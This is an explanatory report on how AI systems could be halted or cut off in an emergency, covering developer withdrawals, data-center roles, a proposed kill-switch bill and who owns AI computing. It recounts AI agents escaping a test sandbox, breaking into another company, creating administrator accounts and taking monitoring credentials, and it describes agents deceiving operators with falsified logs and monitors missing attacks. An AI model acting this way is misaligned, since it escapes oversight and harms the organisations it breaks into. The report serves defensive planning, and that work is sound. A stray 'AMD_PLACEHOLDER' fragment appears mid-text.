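# Chokepoints for halting AI computing and network access in an emergency

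## What has to be stopped, and the steps available for stopping it

An AI system needs computers, electricity and network connections, and different companies usually own or supply each of them. Any of those companies can in principle stop the system or cut it off. How well they could do so in an emergency is now a practical question. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

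The emergency is usually called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* defines it more narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this narrower definition. RAND's definition suits a study of shutdown better because it also covers incidents that people could still end easily by acting early.

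A lever is a practical means of stopping or isolating a running AI system. A chokepoint is a place where a few actors hold a lever over a large share of the world's computing or connectivity. The available levers depend on what a running system consists of.

### The parts of a running system

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that were set during training. The file does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI arithmetic, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Serving software then passes requests to the model and returns its output. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original in place.

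A model on its own only turns input into output. Developers make it into an agent by adding software. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and a program that coordinates them. The scaffolding is tiny compared with the model's weights and can run on a laptop or a cheap rented server, sending every request over the internet to a model in a data center hundreds of miles away.

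The agent also needs credentials, meaning passwords, accounts and tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password). With credentials an agent can read mail, change code or make payments, and with a cloud account and a means of payment it can rent more machines. Revoking credentials is therefore one way to restrain it, though somebody has to notice the need. Anthropic (2026), in comments to NIST, argued that the institute's guidance on security incidents is aimed at detecting attackers and stolen access, and that people following it would miss a system that holds valid credentials, keeps within its permissions and pursues the wrong goal. One of the company's examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

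The last two items on the list are electricity and network links. Cutting the electricity stops the machines, while cutting the network links leaves them computing but unable to reach anything outside.

### What "stopping it" can mean

The narrowest target is a single agent. An operator can end its process and revoke its credentials while the underlying model keeps serving everyone else. Commercial tools can do this. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios.

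Stopping a model is a larger step than stopping a single agent. If a developer withdraws a model from its own servers, every agent that relies on those servers loses access to it, but agents using copies elsewhere do not. Shutting down a facility stops every machine in the building, including those of customers unconnected to the incident. Stopping every copy of a model requires finding them first, and nobody has a list of the copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

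Levers also differ in whether they halt a system or isolate it. Halting a system stops its computation, while isolating it cuts its network connections and may leave the computation running. An isolated system cannot reach new victims or send copies of itself beyond the cut, but it can still act on anything on its side. The difference is smaller for an agent whose scaffolding and model run in different places, because cutting the link between them stops the agent from working, at least until the scaffolding connects to another model.

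Whoever restarts the machines after a halt can also restart the model, because its weights stay on the disk. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident, from threat neutralization, which removes its cause, and argues that responders must finish neutralizing the threat before they relax containment. Otherwise the incident can start again. Halting and isolating are both forms of containment.

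### Why a copy in use is harder to find than a training run

The memory that a model's weights occupy is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, says its eight-accelerator DGX B200 server has 1,440 GB of accelerator memory and draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts. One such server, less than half a meter high, can hold the whole model with about 440 GB left for working memory. The company says the server's successor, the DGX B300, has 2,100 GB and draws about the same power.

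The largest open-weight models now exceed a trillion parameters, and the arithmetic still holds for them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had put its flagship model online for anyone to deploy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of an earlier one, Kimi K3, and for Kimi K3 there are detailed measurements. The chipmaker AMD_PLACEHOLDER

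AMD (2026) found that the model's 2.78 trillion parameters fill 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte each. That is too much for one DGX B200, but two could hold it. AMD loaded the model onto a single machine with eight of its own accelerators, which left enough memory for a very long conversation. It then checked that the model worked by testing it on 1,319 mathematics questions. AMD's launch settings allow up to 64 requests at once, so one machine could run dozens of agents, though perhaps slowly.

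Moonshot recommends far more hardware than that. According to the cloud company Northflank, it advises using 64 or more accelerators, which would mean at least eight servers of this size. Northflank treats this as a recommendation for commercial service, not a minimum. Even eight servers draw only a little over 100 kilowatts.

Training takes far more hardware than serving. NVIDIA (2024) projects its server's performance on both tasks using the same 1.8-trillion-parameter model, assuming one server for serving and 4,096 for training. At 14.3 kilowatts per server, the training cluster would draw about 59 megawatts, excluding cooling. These are a vendor's illustrations and don't establish the minimum hardware needed, but a ratio of thousands to one leaves plenty of room for error. A 59-megawatt load needs its own arrangements with a utility, while the load from a single server does not stand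 out in an office building.

One copy of a model running on eight accelerators doesn't stand out in a large data center either. A 100-megawatt site on NVIDIA's newest design holds about 40,000 accelerators, enough for 5,000 groups of eight, and an observer outside the fence could not tell which group was running the model that had to be stopped. Eight accelerators are only enough for one copy, however. A system running many thousands of agents at full speed would need many machines, which would increase its owner's bills and power use.

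### A ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the steps available in the United States in order of escalation. Cutting electrical power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
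| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
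| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing abroad |

(A deployer is an organization that runs or builds on a model. Transit providers carry other networks' traffic to the whole internet, internet exchanges are sites where many networks connect, and a colocation operator rents out space for other companies' machines.)

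Shutting down the model, the facility or the grid supply is meant to halt the computation, while revoking credentials or disconnecting networks leaves it running. Broader steps also depend on people who know less about the AI system and have more unrelated customers to consider.

Every step above the first depends on detection, and the evidence on detection is mixed at best. Axios reports a test of the automated monitoring that Anthropic described for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, 20 went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were detected in all ten. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the result doesn't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehavior.

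Colgan and colleagues identify four ways in which the steps before a power cut could all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The AI system may have compromised the developer's credentials and monitoring. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

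They think officials would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut it down. In their illustration, a developer licenses closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains them further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It also extracts payments that look like consulting fees and gives the firm falsified logs.

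The paper uses an invented scenario, chosen to favor a power cut. Even so, it concludes that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop because of backup power and legal uncertainties.

They add a caveat that applies to every method of shutdown. Some agents, they write, seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and order one. The serving calculation narrows this caveat somewhat, because almost any device can run the scaffolding but very few can hold a trillion-parameter model. An agent that moves to a laptop must either use a much smaller model or keep calling a large one over the network, and in the second case the large model's operator can still cut off the agent's access.

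Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, start from the problem that the Brown scenario assumes away, namely finding the system. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. Their list for emergency shutdown has four entries:

- Track down the hardware a rogue AI is running on, for instance through its IP address. This could be easy if it occupies a few data centers, and effectively impossible if many copies run on consumer machines.
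- Reduce its spread, with strict identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms, and by repairing security flaws in advance.
- Shut it down as a last resort. For systems outside data centers they suggest research into cutting parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons and cyber weapons, and say it is unclear whether any of this is feasible.
- Put circuit breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not cascade.

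Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down AI confined to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. The Brown paper is more pessimistic, but most of the obstacles it describes are legal and organizational, and backup generators are an obstacle only to someone cutting the power from outside. An operator willing to switch off the machines faces neither problem.

### Six tests for a lever

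These levers are so different that comparing them requires common criteria. One is who holds the lever: which person or company could use it today, and whether anyone else could compel them to. Another is speed, measured from the first alarm until the lever takes effect. This includes the time people spend deciding, which may be the longest part, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

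A step is precise to the extent that it stops only the target, and complete to the extent that it stops all of the target. Revoking an agent's known credentials is precise, but incomplete if the agent has others. Cutting grid power to a shared building is imprecise, and also incomplete if the generators start.

Side effects are harm to people outside the incident, and they depend on what else a step shuts down. Losing an hour of video streaming is a nuisance, but Gruetzemacher points out that a widespread power outage could disable life-support equipment.

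The last test is reversibility, or how quickly and fully the holder can undo the action. An operator can justify ordering a suspension on weak evidence if lifting it takes only a minute. But easy reversal also lets a rogue system resume if someone lifts the suspension too soon.

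## How a developer withdraws its own model

The developer of a closed model, one whose weights are unpublished, has the most direct way to shut it off. Customers can use the model only through the developer's own servers or through cloud companies that resell it, so the developer can withdraw it from all of them without anyone cutting a cable or entering a building. In the summer of 2026, two developers had to withdraw models quickly. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a government order. OpenAI took about three weeks from the first alert to permanently stop a series of tests in which its agents were breaking into other computers.

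### From closing access to locking the weights

Each request to a hosted model names the model and carries an API key, which identifies the customer's account. A gateway checks both before passing the request on. The quickest way to withdraw the model is to make the gateway reject any request that names it. Engineers can change this setting remotely, and the change affects every customer at once. It also stops agents in the middle of long jobs, because they work by sending a series of separate requests, and the next one fails.

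Revoking a key shuts out only one customer, or one agent if that agent has its own key. Neither step stops the computation. Requests already under way may finish, and the developer's own staff may be able to reach the model without going through the public gateway. To halt the computation, the developer has to end the serving processes and prevent new ones from starting. Ending them clears the weights from the accelerators' memory, but anyone who can read the weights file could load them again, so the developer also has to restrict access to that file.

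Access through resellers has to be closed separately. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered its customers two ways to reach the model (AWS, 2026). One was Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within AWS. To close a route like this, the developer has to ask the cloud company to cut off access on its side.

### What a withdrawal cannot reach

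These methods work only if the developer, or a cooperative reseller, controls the machines. The developer can't shut down a stolen copy of the weights. It also can't shut down a copy that a licensee runs on leased hardware, as in the Brown University scenario, unless the license came with some technical control over the deployment. The developer can tell the licensee to stop, and can sue if it refuses.

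The same goes for anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face's investigators wanted an AI model to help them read their logs, but the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Z.ai could have taken down the download page, but the copy on Hugging Face's machines would have kept working.

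### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, which was reselling Fable 5, then found a way to prompt it past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding in a call to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Fortune (2026) reports that this call prompted the government's response.

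Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe. The models were still up when a letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

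The letter used export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer can sort its users by account, by key and roughly by location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Anthropic therefore went further than the letter required and disabled both models for everyone. It left its other models running.

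Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 00:50 UTC on June 13, according to the outage tracker IsDown (2026). That was 8:50 pm in Washington, three hours and 29 minutes after the letter arrived. AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). These are announcement times, and access may have ended somewhat earlier or later. Even so, about four hours is fast for a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Measured from the 1 pm call, the shutdown took nearly eight hours, and more than half of that time passed before the order arrived.

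Companies that offered Fable 5 through their own services reacted in different ways. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Requests for the model failed at Netlify, a web-hosting company, which acknowledged the problem the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

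The substitution served Notion's customers well, but it would be a weakness in a loss-of-control emergency. An agent whose software switches to another model keeps its credentials, its instructions and its notes on what it was doing, and carries on with slightly less ability. To stop a particular agent by withdrawing its model, responders would have to find out whether it has a fallback model and who supplies it.

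The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations (roughly 100, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, about 18 days after the suspension. Anthropic had promised only to restore access through cloud platforms as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a user running Fable 5 on Bedrock that same day.

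Turning the models back on took about a day once the government agreed. In the two weeks before that, Anthropic and officials reviewed Amazon's report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds for the order. In its tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the suspension withdrew two products but left the worrying ability available in other models.

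### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity. Nobody sent OpenAI a letter naming the model to shut down. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the times are in UTC.

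| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, which the rules did not allow |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software server |
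| July 5 | Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | After repairs, the cyber tests resume |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
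| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. It blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

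On July 19 the responders stopped the first run five and a half hours after an alert, but most of the delay came earlier. The on-call staff had identified the right set of tests on June 27 but let it continue. The leaders who handled the outage on July 5 did not know about the agents' improvised message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Agents regained internet access on July 8, the day after testing resumed. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

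By then Hugging Face had already ended the attack, without knowing who the attacker was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Hugging Face did so two days after detecting the attack.

On July 29, six days after OpenAI staff reported the whole model family shut down, another version turned up. OpenAI had trained the model, owned or rented the machines it ran on, and had strong reason to find every copy, so the incident bears on any plan that depends on stopping all copies of a model. In its August report, the company said it was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole organization.

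Anthropic had a much easier job in June. The letter named two products, each with a public name and a gateway in front of it, and the company only had to decide to comply. Nobody could have written such a letter about OpenAI's research model before July 20, because neither company had connected the tests to the break-in. Fable 5 also did nothing to stay in service, whereas OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The few hours that the June withdrawal took are therefore a fair estimate for a cooperative developer that already knows which model to stop, but an optimistic one for any other case.

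OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. It is expanding its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes as it reasons, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. It pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty that let the tests continue in June would instead lead staff to pause them, within about an hour of a flag if everything works as intended.

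OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved those monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of misbehavior. The notes may also misrepresent the model's aims. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

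The rule still relies on people responding to alerts. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds, and ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. False alarms would then be expensive because of the scale of the work they would pause. After the incident, the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it restarted one large run only on August 28, according to OpenAI's later account.

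### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to withdraw their models. It comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

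The bill would cover a company only if it meets two financial thresholds. The computing power used to develop its system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar. These conditions would cover the largest commercial developers but miss a well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and few sales, at least until the department revised the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

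Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

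As written, these emergency powers probably would not have applied to either of the summer's cases. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they got out. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, but an emergency is a bad time to settle that question. The research model was also unreleased, so it probably would not have met the conditions on revenue and outside users. In the June case, the government was worried that people might misuse Fable 5, but no covered incident had taken place.

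Lieu nonetheless cites the June order in support of the bill. He argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies, and that it had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill's graduated steps address that complaint, but its definition of an incident would have to be wider for an official to use them against a newly discovered jailbreak.

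The two sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office. The text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits that incident so badly. In an August 6 interview republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

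One objection to any built-in switch, whether or not a law requires it, is that attackers would want to control or disable it, because it can stop a model for hundreds of millions of people. Someone who captured the switch could cause an outage at a chosen moment in every hospital or bank that relied on the model, or could quietly disable the switch so that it failed when needed. The attacker might be the AI system itself. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator access to a research cluster and credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report therefore advises companies to assume that models will try to attack the systems that control them.

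The bill's text offers supporters a partial reply. The company would keep the switch and the government would send it an order, so officials would hold no remote control for a hacker to steal. Developers can also already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did with two of its own in an evening without any such law. On this view, the bill adds a duty to keep the mechanism working and creates little new to attack.

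That addresses fears of a shutdown button controlled by the government. It does less to address the risk that someone takes over the company's own controls, because the bill sets no security requirements for the shutdown mechanism. The department could cover security in the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days. One safeguard would be to require two people to approve a full shutdown, though reaching the second person would take up some of OpenAI's 30 minutes.

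## Who owns and hosts AI computing

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that withdrew models in the summer of 2026, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These companies are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates how much AI hardware exists, who owns it and where it is. If a developer can't or won't stop its model, responders have to turn to the companies that own the chips and run the data centers.

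### The companies behind one data center

Running a model in a data center involves six roles, and a different company can fill each of them. A landowner holds the site. A building operator runs the halls, power supply and cooling. A chip owner has bought the accelerators, and a cloud operator runs the software that lets customers use them. A tenant rents the capacity. The developer trained the model and may also be the tenant.

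Google combines several of these roles. It owns chips of its own design, rents some out as a cloud company and develops its models on others. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, several companies divide the roles. Epoch AI ranks the campus second among known AI data centers by computing power, with the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s and 824 megawatts of computing equipment. (An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one H100, an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit.) Oracle buys the chips. According to Epoch AI, it leases its data centers and spends most of its capital on equipment, so a landlord is also involved. OpenAI, Oracle's largest cloud customer, rents the computing power and develops the models.

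| Role | At Abilene | What it could switch off | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Oracle's landlord | Nothing quickly; it could only enforce or end a lease | Reach the machines |
| Building operator | The landlord or a contractor | Power and cooling for a hall or the whole campus | Pick out one model or agent |
| Chip owner and cloud operator | Oracle | Single servers, or everything OpenAI rents from it | Stop OpenAI's work at Microsoft or CoreWeave |
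| Tenant and developer | OpenAI | One agent, one model or all of its own work, at every supplier | Cut the power, or stop copies that others hold |

OpenAI's controls are the most precise of these, but Oracle's would be valuable if OpenAI lost control of its own systems. Oracle's controls shouldn't depend on OpenAI's passwords, so agents that had taken over OpenAI's administrator accounts, as some did in July, would still have to break into Oracle to stop it from shutting down the servers.

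Epoch AI points out that outside investors may own part of a data center and that a company may pledge its chips as collateral for a loan. These investors and lenders could press the operator to act but couldn't switch anything off themselves.

A developer has less control when a cloud company resells its model, as AWS did with Fable 5. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may then lack operational control of the servers.

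A company that runs its own data centers may also have outside tenants. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, owns and operates Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center. Its biggest customer is Anthropic, a rival developer, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*.

Responders would need to know who owns and hosts AI computing before an emergency, but public records are incomplete. Globaia republishes Epoch's site records, which have separate fields for a site's owner, users, investors, energy suppliers and builders. For one small site in Atlanta, the last three fields are empty.

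### Shares by company

At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the world total at about 20 million. The shares below are calculated from Epoch's estimates for each owner.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 25% |
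| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | 55% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 4% | 75% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% | 78% |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | 5% | 83% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% | 100% |

The five largest owners of AI computing are the American hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

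No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from the manufacturer's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. NVIDIA, for instance, has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half among the individual companies using estimates from financial analysts, and checks the result against what each company says it spent on equipment. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. For the chips Google designed itself, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

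CoreWeave's figure shows how indirect the evidence can be. In 2024 the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, which works out at

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 watts per chip.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Allowing for the higher power consumption of newer chips, Epoch estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 chips. As a check, Epoch calculated that a fleet of the estimated size should have earned about $4.9 billion in revenue that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

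Few analysts have covered Oracle, and Epoch AI considers its estimate of Oracle's share less certain than others. The estimates count chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. They cover only chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI believes make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power.

An H100e measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but serving a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power grew only 2.6× over the same year. A company with 10% of the world's computing power may therefore have noticeably more or less than 10% of the world's capacity to run agents, which matters for shutdown.

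These figures also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Abilene alone now holds about as much computing power as Oracle's fleet did at the end of 2025. Epoch's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google-designed chips reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That equals two-fifths of the computing power Google owned nine months earlier, though some of the chips may have gone to other buyers.

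### Shares by country

A company's machines are not always in its home country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, point out that neither the company's home country nor the machines' location is enough on its own to give a government control. For example, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch derived these shares from customs records, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them, and added China's own production. The American share is rising. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's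 share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are less powerful.

The Chinese figures need extra caution. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch's data on individual Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The ownership table also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese row. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (central estimate; range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Its method counts most of these under "everyone else", since the chips seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

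The owner, host and user can also be from different countries. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is an Oracle cloud customer. Megaspeed, nominally a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026), who describes the case in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. If an agent escaped human control on such rented machines, the Chinese government might be able to order the tenant to stop it, but the machines would be in another country.

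The number of countries that matter for an emergency halt will probably grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for gigawatt-scale sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11% of the world's computing power by the end of the decade.

### How many companies would have to act

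Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own 55% of known capacity, so they could shut down half of it. Even if Google's own chips were at the bottom of Epoch's range, the three companies would still own about 53%.

It takes six companies to account for three-quarters of AI computing: the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave. Their combined share exceeds three-quarters by less than a percentage point, so a small error in any of the figures would raise the number of companies to seven.

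Reaching nine-tenths is much harder and would probably take more than 22 companies as well as all the Chinese ones. The seven companies in the table own 78%, and adding every Chinese company brings the total to 83%. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 together own less than 4.3%, and adding them leaves the total below 88%. The rest would have to come from owners that nobody has fully counted.

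Halting nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity may not be possible without China's cooperation. The seven largest owners hold about 78% of capacity, Chinese companies hold 5%, and smuggled chips account for 3%. Other owners hold the remaining 14%. To reach nine-tenths without China, the seven largest owners would have to stop, along with the owners of 12 of those 14 percentage points.

These counts assume that each company would take the drastic step of switching off everything it owns. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Together with xAI's 550,000, that is about a sixth of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs other companies' cloud workloads or ranks advertisements, search results and social media posts. A company would therefore want to know which of its machines were involved before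 shutting any down.

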